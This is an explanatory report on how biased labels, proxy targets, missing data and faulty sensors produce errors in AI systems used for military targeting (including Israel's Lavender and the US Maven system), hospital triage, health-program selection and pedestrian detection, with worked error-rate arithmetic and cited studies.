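# Bias and data quality in AI systems used for life-and-death decisions

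## What these systems do and what counts as an error

Armies, hospitals and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can lead to someone's death. The software sorts people or objects into those that call for action and those that do not. For example, it may identify a building as a missile store, a patient as having a deadly infection, or a shape at the kerb as a child. Most such software learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, so faults in the examples tend to appear in the output. Poor data quality covers plain faults such as old records, inaccurate sensor readings, wrong entries, and people missing from the records. People use "bias" to mean two different things and often confuse them.

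In war, these systems are mainly used to recommend targets. The US military's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works now. Palantir builds the platform, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals onto one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. In September 2026, Pentagon officials said that Maven had over 100,000 users,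 double the January figure, and had helped to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

Israel's Lavender system deals with named people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the Gaza war. The Israeli military rejects this account in a 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, which calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people the army may attack. In both accounts, analysts consult Lavender when they work out who belongs to an armed group, but the accounts differ on how much checking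 came afterwards.

Hospitals use similar software to ration attention and organs. In an emergency department, a model may use a patient's pulse, temperature, age and blood tests to estimate their risk of sepsis, the body's runaway and often fatal reaction to an infection. If the risk is above a set level, the software alerts a nurse. Organ allocation uses a ranked list. In the UK, for instance, a score that estimates how much each waiting patient would benefit helps decide who is offered a donor liver. Errors in these systems are seldom obvious, because a patient whom the software ranks too low simply keeps waiting and may die of the disease that put them on the list.

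In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, cameras, radar or laser scanners feed a detector, which outlines each object, gives it a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and attaches a confidence to that class. If the confidence is high enough and the object's path crosses the car's, the car brakes. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody can review the detection before the car has to act. Missing a person can kill someone, and so can braking hard on a motorway for a shadow.

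### From data to act

The US National Security Agency reportedly collected phone records in Pakistan under a programme called Skynet. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), the programme analysed people's travel and contacts and gave each person a score, high for suspected couriers of terrorist groups and low for civilians. The scores then informed decisions about drone strikes, probably as one input among several.

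The process starts with data, which in this case show the driver crossing the city at odd hours and taking calls from hundreds of strangers, a few of whom are fighters. Before anyone trains a model, engineers clean the records and drop what they consider unimportant. Bode and Bhila point out in a post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that bias can enter at this step. Suppose the engineers drop the driver's occupation. Someone then labels each past case "courier" or "not courier", and the software treats those labels as true even if they are wrong. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the people labelled couriers travelled a lot and had many contacts, travel and contacts will raise a person's score.

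The finished model takes in the driver's records and returns a score of, say, 0.83. The score has no effect until the agency picks a threshold, perhaps 0.8 because that produces about as many names as its analysts can review in a week. The driver's score is above the threshold, so he is now a flagged case. An analyst opens his file and makes the human decision, a commander approves it, and the act follows.

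The driver did nothing except drive a taxi. The error arose because his occupation was missing from the data, and the analyst can catch it only if the file contains something the model did not have. If the file shows the same calls and journeys, the analyst will also see a man who looks like a courier. The hospital chain has the same links, with blood tests in place of phone records and "has sepsis" in place of "courier". A fault can enter at any link, as an out-of-date map apparently did before the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, according to the preliminary assessment that Klare describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Bode and Bhila warn that biased outputs become data for later decisions if no review corrects them. For example, a man who dies as a suspected courier may stay in the records as a courier.

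A decision-support system and an autonomous weapon could work the same way up to the threshold. The decision-support system then produces a flag or recommendation and a person formally decides, while the autonomous weapon goes on to act. The ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. It strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal that matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use AI. Landmines meet the definition, as do some of the guns that defend ships against missiles, but a drone that only navigates by itself does not.

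Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in where someone could catch an error. A decision-support system presents a specific target to a person, who can reject it. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly who or what will trigger it. On the ICRC's reading of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), the commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

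In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making one is less clear. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps a person's judgement, when it may weaken it. They also distinguish between systems that organise information, systems that predict and systems that recommend. The dispute over Lavender is partly about which of these it is. The IDF describes it as a tool for organising information. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, which makes the system's recommendation hard to distinguish from a decision.

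### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a system screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 are true cases. The arithmetic is the same whether those cases are fighters in a town or patients with sepsis.

| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 76 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 874 | 884 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 76 are false positives, people whom the system flagged wrongly. The 10 are false negatives, true cases that it missed. Four measures come out of the table:

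- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags: 76 / 950 = 8%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases: 40 / 116, or about 34%.
- Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom it sorts correctly: (40 + 874) / 1,000 = 91.4%.

A system that flags nobody would be right about all 950 people who are not true cases and wrong about the other 50, making it 95% accurate. That is more accurate than the real system, but it would find no true cases. In a hospital, every patient with sepsis would go without an alert. Its accuracy is high because the base rate, the share of true cases among the people screened, is only 5%, and accuracy becomes less informative as the base rate falls.

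The low base rate also explains why about two flags in three are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 8%. The group without the condition is so much larger that 8% of it is more people than 80% of the group with it. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Lowering it until the system finds 45 of the 50 true cases might also produce 190 false flags, reducing precision to 19%. Raising it produces fewer false flags but misses more true cases.

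A single performance figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote the claim by the director of the US agency that runs Maven's image recognition that its models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", which could be true of sensitivity but false of precision. Abraham's sources put Lavender's errors at roughly 10% of cases. If "cases" means the people it marked, its precision is about 90%, and some 3,700 of 37,000 marks would be mistakes. The 10% figure does not determine how many fighters Lavender missed or what share of Gaza's civilians it flagged.

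Filling in the table also requires knowing who the 50 are. For sepsis, later tests and the course of the illness identify them fairly well, though not perfectly. For "fighter", information may be missing, and even a correct label doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on fighters who are wounded or surrendering, as the ICRC stresses, and a person's status can change within moments. A system could correctly label a man as a fighter, so that he is counted in the "true cases" column, and still contribute to an unlawful killing. Whether that label counts as an error depends on whether it was meant to identify fighters or lawful targets.

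### Two senses of bias

Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, found no agreed definition of bias among experts or among governments. In the neutral sense, a system is biased if its performance is skewed towards some feature or setting. Their example is a self-driving car trained on data from London that drives better there. Statisticians use a narrower version, in which bias is a consistent error in one direction. In the other sense, a system is biased if it wrongs a group of people by placing an unfair burden on them.

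The table shows bias in the statistician's sense. The system flags 116 people when there are only 50 true cases, so it leans heavily towards flagging. Suppose the 1,000 people live in two towns, North and South, with 500 people and 25 true cases in each, and the errors split evenly. In each town the system finds 20 true cases, misses 5 and wrongly flags 38 people. It flags far too many people in both towns, but it treats neither town worse than the other.

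In another example with the same people but different errors, the system flags 50 people, of whom 40 are true cases and 10 are not. It also misses 10 true cases, so the number flagged equals the number of true cases. All 20 errors are in South. In North, the system finds all 25 true cases and flags nobody wrongly. In South, it finds 15, misses 10 and wrongly flags 10. It therefore flags neither too many nor too few people in either town. Yet sensitivity is 100% in North and 60% in South, and every wrongly flagged person lives in South. Overall accuracy is higher than before, at 98%.

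A system can also be skewed on purpose. A hospital may set its sepsis threshold low, accepting many needless checks to miss fewer patients. This is partly why diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have argued over whether bias is always unwanted. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments agree to use "bias" in the fairness sense, meaning skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender or class. Bode and Bhila similarly object to the phrase "unintended bias" in a 2023 report by UN government experts. They argue that a purely technical reading underplays the harm to particular groups, and that discrimination in war can be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

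They have a point about intent. But if bias meant only unfairness, the system that wrongly flags 38 people in each town would not count as biased, even though it wrongly flags 76 people in total. An assessment of any such system has to cover both how many errors it makes and whom they affect, because the answer to one question does not settle the other.

### Why more data does not cure bias

Collecting more data reduces random error but not systematic error. Random error is the scatter that comes from having seen only some of the cases, and it shrinks because chance mistakes in opposite directions cancel as the cases accumulate. Systematic error has the same cause and pushes in the same direction each time, so it does not cancel. For an average over *n* independent cases, the expected squared error is *b*² + *s*²/*n*, where *b* is the systematic error and *s* is the scatter of a single case.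 As *n* grows, *s*²/*n* shrinks towards zero while *b*² stays the same.

Suppose an agency wants to know what share of adults in a district are fighters, and the true share is 5%. Its labelling rule also counts anyone who shares a phone with a fighter, so 8% of adults get the label. In a random sample of 100 adults, the labelled share will fall between about 3% and 13% nineteen times out of twenty, a range that includes the true share. With 10,000 adults, the range narrows to between 7.5% and 8.5%, so the estimate is more precise but the range no longer includes the true share. Similarly, training a model on more of these labels makes it better at predicting who will receive the label, including people who only share a phone with a fighter.

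Different data can help where more of the same data cannot. If a self-driving car trained in London has to drive in Lagos, another million hours of London driving would do little, but a few thousand hours in Lagos might help a good deal. Similarly, an agency that has labelled people as fighters needs to find out which of them really are, even if it can check only a few hundred.

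## How labels teach a system the wrong target

A model learns to reproduce its labels, so if the labels describe something other than what the users want to know, the model gets good at predicting that instead.

Sometimes the people who write the labels use too broad a category, so that "fighter" also covers people who merely work for the same government as the fighters. In other cases they have no record of what they want the system to predict, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. A hospital might use the cost of a patient's care last year as a proxy for how ill the patient is. Israel's Lavender system is the most serious reported example of an overly broad category, and a US program that picks patients for extra care is the best-measured example of a proxy.

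### How Lavender learned who was a fighter

Abraham's investigation, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published in April 2024, traces Lavender to a change of policy. In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home, and officers compiled evidence of each one's rank and address. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. But according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., "we didn't know who the junior operatives were," because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

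The army therefore had labels for the members it knew and wanted a list of the ones it did not. According to the officers, Lavender used mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics, or "features", of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for the same features in everyone else, and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Someone with several incriminating features got a high rating and became a potential target.

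The most specific examples of features come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who described a "target machine" of this kind without naming Lavender. People would choose the first features, and the machine would later find others. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often would raise a person's rating. Many people who are not fighters fit these descriptions, and one of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime.

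A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when labelling the training data. It included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig survivors out of rubble. The source did not consider these people militants. He said including them should worry even someone who thought they deserved to die, because the software would learn the communication patterns of civil defence workers and then search the whole population for people with similar patterns.

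His point can be put more exactly. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The training list contains confirmed members, and everyone else is unlabelled, meaning that nobody has recorded whether they are fighters or not. Suppose the list holds a share *c* of all fighters, whatever their habits, and nobody else. Among people with a given set of features *x*, the chance of being on the list is then *c* times the chance of being a fighter. The model can learn only who is likely to be on the list, but because *c* is the same for everyone, ranking people by that chance also ranks them by how likely they are to be fighters. If the list also holds a share *d* of all civil defence workers, the chance becomes

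P(on list | *x*) = *c* · P(fighter | *x*) + *d* · P(civil defence worker | *x*)

and the ranking can go badly wrong. Say that *c* and *d* are both 10%. A hundred people phone a rescue station every day, of whom 60 are civil defence workers and 5 are fighters. About 6.5 of them will be on the list. Another hundred people have a different calling pattern, and 30 of them are fighters and none works in civil defence. About 3 of them will be on the list. The model will rate the first group more than twice as high, though it has a sixth as many fighters. With a clean list the figures would have been 0.5 and 3, and the ranking would have been right.

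Even a list without errors would have needed to be representative of fighters. It is doubtful that this list was, because the army had mostly tracked senior members and wanted to find junior ones.

### The threshold, the 37,000 names and the sample

B. said that the rating threshold for targeting someone changed with demand. On a day without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", he said, and superiors shouted at the officers to bring more. Ben Daniel (2026) provides some support for this pressure in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay that relays a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

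The figure of 37,000 names was a peak. B. said that the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that when the army defined the term more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence personnel. He was describing two different adjustments as if they were one. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known members less closely. Widening the definition changes who counts as a known member, so if the team retrains the model, a person's rating can rise even if their own records have not changed.

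For about the first two weeks of the war, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. Abraham's sources said the army approved Lavender's sweeping use because of that result. From then on, officers treated a Lavender marking much like an order, and they did not have to ask why Lavender had marked a man or look at the raw intelligence on him.

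The only remaining check was a 20-second confirmation that the target was male. Officers listened to the person's voice, because the military wings have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human". The check could catch a mistake only if the person was a woman. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the check would have missed all of these.

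### How far the evidence goes

The Israeli military denies the core of this. It told Abraham in 2024 that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that such systems are "auxiliary tools", and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It repeated the denial after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary for which Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *'NAZA'*). In a seven-point reply, the military said that AI has never independently selected targets and that only authorised intelligence officers identify them (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*). It also objected that the interviewees mostly knew the early intelligence stages and were speculating about how the army approved strikes. The Guardian, which co-produced the film, answered that it was false to present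 the interviewees as junior officers, and that the investigation also drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources (Maariv, 2026, *After the IDF's Response*).

The objection about early stages counts against claims about who approved a strike and why, but much less against claims about labels, because training, rating and the sample check all happen in the intelligence stage. None of the seven points covers what went into the training data or how often Lavender was wrong.

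Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The evidence for the general mechanism does not depend on anonymous witnesses. It includes the Unit 8200 commander's book and a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of the unit's AI centre described software that learns from lists of known militants and rates other people by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Neither man named Lavender, and both insisted that people make the final decision. The claim that civil defence workers were in the training data comes from one source, although B. separately described such workers appearing in the output.

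The witnesses' accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. Automatic use began about two weeks into the war, but another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only the first week or two. It is therefore uncertain how many of the 37,000 people were attacked by the army because of their rating.

### What "10% wrong" would mean

The officers drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90% is a figure for precision, and the estimate of about 3,700 mistakes in 37,000 names follows from it. Checking several hundred names leaves some uncertainty. If the sample was 300 names and the checkers confirmed 270, the 95% margin of error is

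1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. Between 6.6% and 13.4% of the marks would be wrong, which is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

That range holds only if the sample came from the same list as the 37,000, and the moving threshold makes this doubtful. Each time the threshold is lowered, the list gains people who resemble known members less than those already on it, so if the rating carries any information, a larger share of the new names will be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the officers took their sample when Lavender had marked 20,000 people, 90% of them correctly, and that the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, of which 60% were right. The full list would contain 2,000 mistakes from the original names and 6,800 from the additions, an error rate of about 24%, but officers would still be quoting the 10% from their sample.

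A more serious problem is that the checkers measured "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a policeman on its payroll was affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. Yet elsewhere in the same article, Abraham takes the result to mean that 10% of the targets were not members of the military wing. One of the officers called the boundary vague, and asked whether a man counts if he helps Hamas without a salary or has left it.

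Suppose that 45 of the 270 confirmed names belonged to police officers and civil defence workers. A checker who used the loose definition would pass all 45. Only 225 of the 300 would be members of the military wing, a precision of 75%, and the list of 37,000 would contain 9,250 people who were not members. Checking 3,000 names under the same definition would have reduced the margin of error to about one point, but the estimate would still have been a misleading 90%.

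*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems can increase a state's power to coerce, lists the loose definition of a target and the 10% error rate as separate factors in Gaza. But the error rate depends on the definition, because a checker will count fewer errors when the definition is looser. An army could bring the reported rate down to almost nothing by widening the definition far enough.

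### When the test shares the mistake

The same thing can happen to any system whose training and test labels come from one source. For example, a test might include 1,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, 50 are civil defence workers and 850 are neither.

In one version, careless clerks have entered 5% of all labels wrongly, at random. Because these errors follow no pattern, the model can still learn to identify fighters perfectly if it has enough examples. In the test, it then disagrees with the 50 wrong labels, and each disagreement counts as an error. In another version, the clerks make no mistakes but follow instructions to label every civil defence worker as a fighter. The model learns this rule, flags 150 people, and agrees with every label in the test.

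| | Random slips | Civil defence workers labelled as fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured against the labels | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy measured against the facts | 100% | 95% |
| Flagged people who really are fighters | 100 of 100 | 100 of 150 |

The model that is always right gets the lower mark. More generally, if a model is right with probability *a*, and labels with two possible values are wrong with probability *e* independently of the model's errors, then

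measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a model is right 90% of the time and its test labels are wrong 5% of the time, it will appear to be right 86% of the time, provided the two sets of errors are independent. That 86% includes half a percentage point from cases where the model and the label are both wrong, and therefore agree. When the model has learned its errors from the same labelling rule, the model and the labels are wrong about the same people, and the test counts each shared error as a success.

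Engineers therefore have a reason to inspect the labels when random slips lower the score, but not when a shared error leaves it high. A second checker with the same instructions won't catch the shared error. To find it, somebody has to compare the output with information that does not come from the labelling rule. For Lavender, that would have meant looking for evidence of service in the military wing specifically. No such comparison is public, but researchers have made one in medicine.

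### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Places are limited, so software scores patients to find those who need the help most. Illness is hard to reduce to a single number, but every insurer records spending, so developers often train the software to predict a patient's future cost. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an industry estimate that tools of this kind screen about 200 million Americans a year.

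In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product at an academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The product did not use race as an input. The hospital's records of each patient's chronic conditions gave the researchers a separate measure of health, which a test on the usual labels lacks. They used it to compare Black and White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, which selected the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

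The software predicted costs, the target its makers had chosen, equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes in revisiting the case. But US health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care, so an accurate forecast of spending gives Black patients lower scores. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have found nothing wrong.

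Obermeyer's team then trained their own models on the same data, changing only the label. The table compares the patients who scored in the top 3% under two of the labels.

| Label used in training | Share of all patients' costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all chronic conditions that the top 3% account for | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
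| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts the label it was trained on better than the other model does, so a hospital's choice between them would depend on whether it tested them on cost or on illness. Someone has to decide what the programme is for before testing can show which model is better.

Later articles usually quote a larger change. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, for instance, gives a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% as the effect of replacing the proxy. Those figures are the Black share of automatically enrolled patients before and after a simulation that measured the original disparity. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. A new label had a smaller effect, though still close to a doubling.

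*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the study covered only one product at one hospital. But the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, without requiring new patients or a new kind of model.

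### Choosing a better label

Since then, checking the choice of label has become standard. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* puts it in the first stage of review, before any question about the model, when reviewers check whether the predicted quantity is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes. Comparing possible labels need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tried on the cost example. They took 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, and labelled them by total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They report that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased label.

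The method still works only if one of the available labels is good. A count of diagnosed conditions is itself a proxy, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Asking the people concerned sometimes produces a better label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the work of Pierson and colleagues on knee pain as its case study. Black patients report more pain than White patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe, which can make the extra pain seem to have no physical cause in the knee. Pierson's team trained a model to predict the patient's reported pain from the X-ray, instead of the doctor's grade. The doctors' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the new model's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the difference was therefore visible in the X-rays, and a model trained on the doctors' grades would have learned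 to overlook it as well.

When a label is bad, giving the model more information can make matters worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) recommends dropping a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the outcome the proxy stands in for, or the reverse. The Unit 8200 commander gave the opposite advice in his book: "The more information, and the more variety, the better." If the training list includes civil defence workers, for example, daily calls to a rescue station make it more likely that a person is on the list, but may well make it less likely that he is a fighter. If so, dropping the calls would make the model worse at predicting the list and better at finding fighters, but a test that used the list as its answer key would show only that the model had become worse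 at predicting the list.

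## People missing from the data and sensors that misread them

Even when the labels are correct, a model can work poorly for people who were rare in its training data, because training optimizes average performance. A sensor can also give the model a wrong measurement, such as a blood oxygen reading that is too high. Engineers and governments tend to propose more representative data for both problems, but more representative data cannot make the sensor accurate.

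### A group that is 1% of the data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are across all the examples. If 1% of the examples come from one group, then

average loss = 0.99 × (loss on everyone else) + 0.01 × (loss on the group)

and the group supplies 1% of the pressure to get its cases right.

Suppose engineers train a pedestrian detector on images of 100,000 people, of whom 99,000 are walking and 1,000 use wheelchairs. The detector could recognise people mainly by a tall, narrow outline or mainly by their head and shoulders.

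| | Outline | Head and shoulders |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers missed | 2,970 (3%) | 3,960 (4%) |
| Wheelchair users missed | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) |
| Total missed | 3,570 | 4,060 |

If every miss counts equally in the loss, training will favour the outline, which misses 490 fewer people in total but misses six in ten wheelchair users. A test on the same mix of people would show 96.4% sensitivity, so nobody would see a reason to object.

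The choice changes once wheelchair users make up about 2% of the images. The engineers could reach that share by photographing another 1,000 wheelchair users or by counting each existing image of them twice, which changes the totals to 4,170 and 4,160. A small group can therefore change the choice without making up half of the data, though in this example the change also means missing another 990 walkers.

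A larger model might learn both cues and avoid the trade-off. It would still need enough examples to cover the variety within the group, and 1,000 images may include very few wheelchairs at night or from behind. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors for *PMMA*, a new dataset of people with mobility aids. They needed nine categories, five for wheelchairs alone, because a person pushing an empty wheelchair looks different from a person sitting in one. An older dataset has more than 17,000 images, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that they all come from indoor settings such as hospitals. A detector could be trained on thousands of those images without any of them showing a wheelchair at a kerb.

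### Civilians taken for threats, and civilians not detected

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe two ways such gaps could kill people in war. Software may mistake civilians for threats, or it may not detect them at all.

In a summary for the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo use prepaid phone cards as an example of how a system could mistake civilians for threats. A developer might treat the cards as a sign of a fighter without knowing that migrant workers also use them heavily. Missing data can produce the same error without anyone choosing the rule. Suppose 80% of known fighters use prepaid cards, but only 10% of the civilians in the training data do, because most of those civilians are settled residents with phone contracts.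 A model trained on this data will multiply the odds that someone is a fighter by eight if they use a prepaid card. In a district of migrant workers where 70% of civilians use the cards, it should multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

In some places, men carry rifles to hunt or fire them at celebrations, so software that has learned to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy may flag a wedding as hostile. A system with no data on how people with disabilities behave may also classify them as threats, for instance if they shout or do not respond to others. Surrender is hard to cover in training data because it is rare and varies between cultures. Several experts SIPRI consulted raised the cultural differences as an objection to a weapon that would hold fire when it detects raised arms.

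The risk of not detecting civilians arises mainly when software estimates who is near a target. If its training images include no wheelchairs, it may not count the people in them. It may also use phone activity as a proxy for people. If it assumes that six in ten residents carry an active phone, it will report 50 people in a poor street where only 30 of the 100 residents carry one. International humanitarian law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and a commander relying on this estimate would consider only half of the people at risk. This error is harder to catch than a wrongly named suspect, because an analyst can reject a name on a list, but the 50 missing residents are not on any list.

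SIPRI reasoned its way to these scenarios from the literature, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It gives no figures for how often either error happens. The phone card example resembles one in the Unit 8200 commander's book, which lists frequent changes of phone as a suspicious feature. There is no comparable report about wheelchairs. Measurements have to come from systems that researchers can test openly.

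### Pedestrians

Researchers can test a detector on images of ordinary streets by marking every pedestrian and counting how many it finds. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for eight detectors, using 8,311 images from Europe and the United States. The researchers labelled people's apparent age and sex by hand, and used existing skin-tone labels for the one dataset that had them. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

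| | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

By far the largest gap is between children and adults, and better detectors did not close it. The detector that did best on adults missed 5% of them and 27% of children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, but children are also smaller, so the detector has fewer pixels to work with. Li and colleagues show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small outlines, but this does not establish how much of the gap comes from size and how much from rarity. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because adding pictures of children to the training data would not give the detector more pixels for each child, as a sharper camera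 would.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that rarity is only part of the cause. It tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Three-quarters of these people had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them 4.9 percentage points more often, on average, than people with bent arms. They also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, although each group made up about 30% of the data. That gap is worrying because a person crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. The detectors also did worse on people whose legs were together, as when waiting at a crossing, perhaps because a straight, still figure looks too much like a post.

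The findings on skin tone have changed over time. A 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues, cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, found that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. The idea that self-driving cars fail to see Black pedestrians comes from results like this. In Li and colleagues' tests, the average gap was 0.44 points and not statistically significant. Three detectors showed a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer detector, YOLO11, which found between 82% and 83% of people in every demographic group and did slightly better on darker skin, though that test used general photographs instead of street scenes.

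So current evidence supports concern about children much more strongly than concern about skin tone. But none of these figures is a collision rate. The researchers tested detectors on single images, while a car receives many frames a second and may also have radar.

### Chest X-rays

Hospitals have better records of who their patients were and what was wrong with them. In an early study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models were more likely to classify an ill patient as healthy if the patient was female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

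Newer models show the same pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CheXzero, which was trained on X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels, so it had less opportunity to absorb labelling errors like those that affected the cost-based software. CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists at finding several conditions in 666 test images, but the share of disease it missed varied more between groups than the radiologists' did. In a much larger US dataset, it was more likely to miss disease in women, in patients aged 18 to 40 and in Black patients, and more likely still in Black women. In a Spanish dataset, the gap between women and men was over 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

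Using the same threshold for everyone can make a model miss more disease in one group, even if it distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones equally well in every group. For example, a model might give five ill patients in one group scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, and five in a second group the same scores minus 0.1. If it flags everyone who scores at least 0.55, it catches all five patients in the first group but only three in the second. If healthy patients' scores also differ by 0.1, the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones equally well in both groups, and it raises fewer false alarms in the second group.

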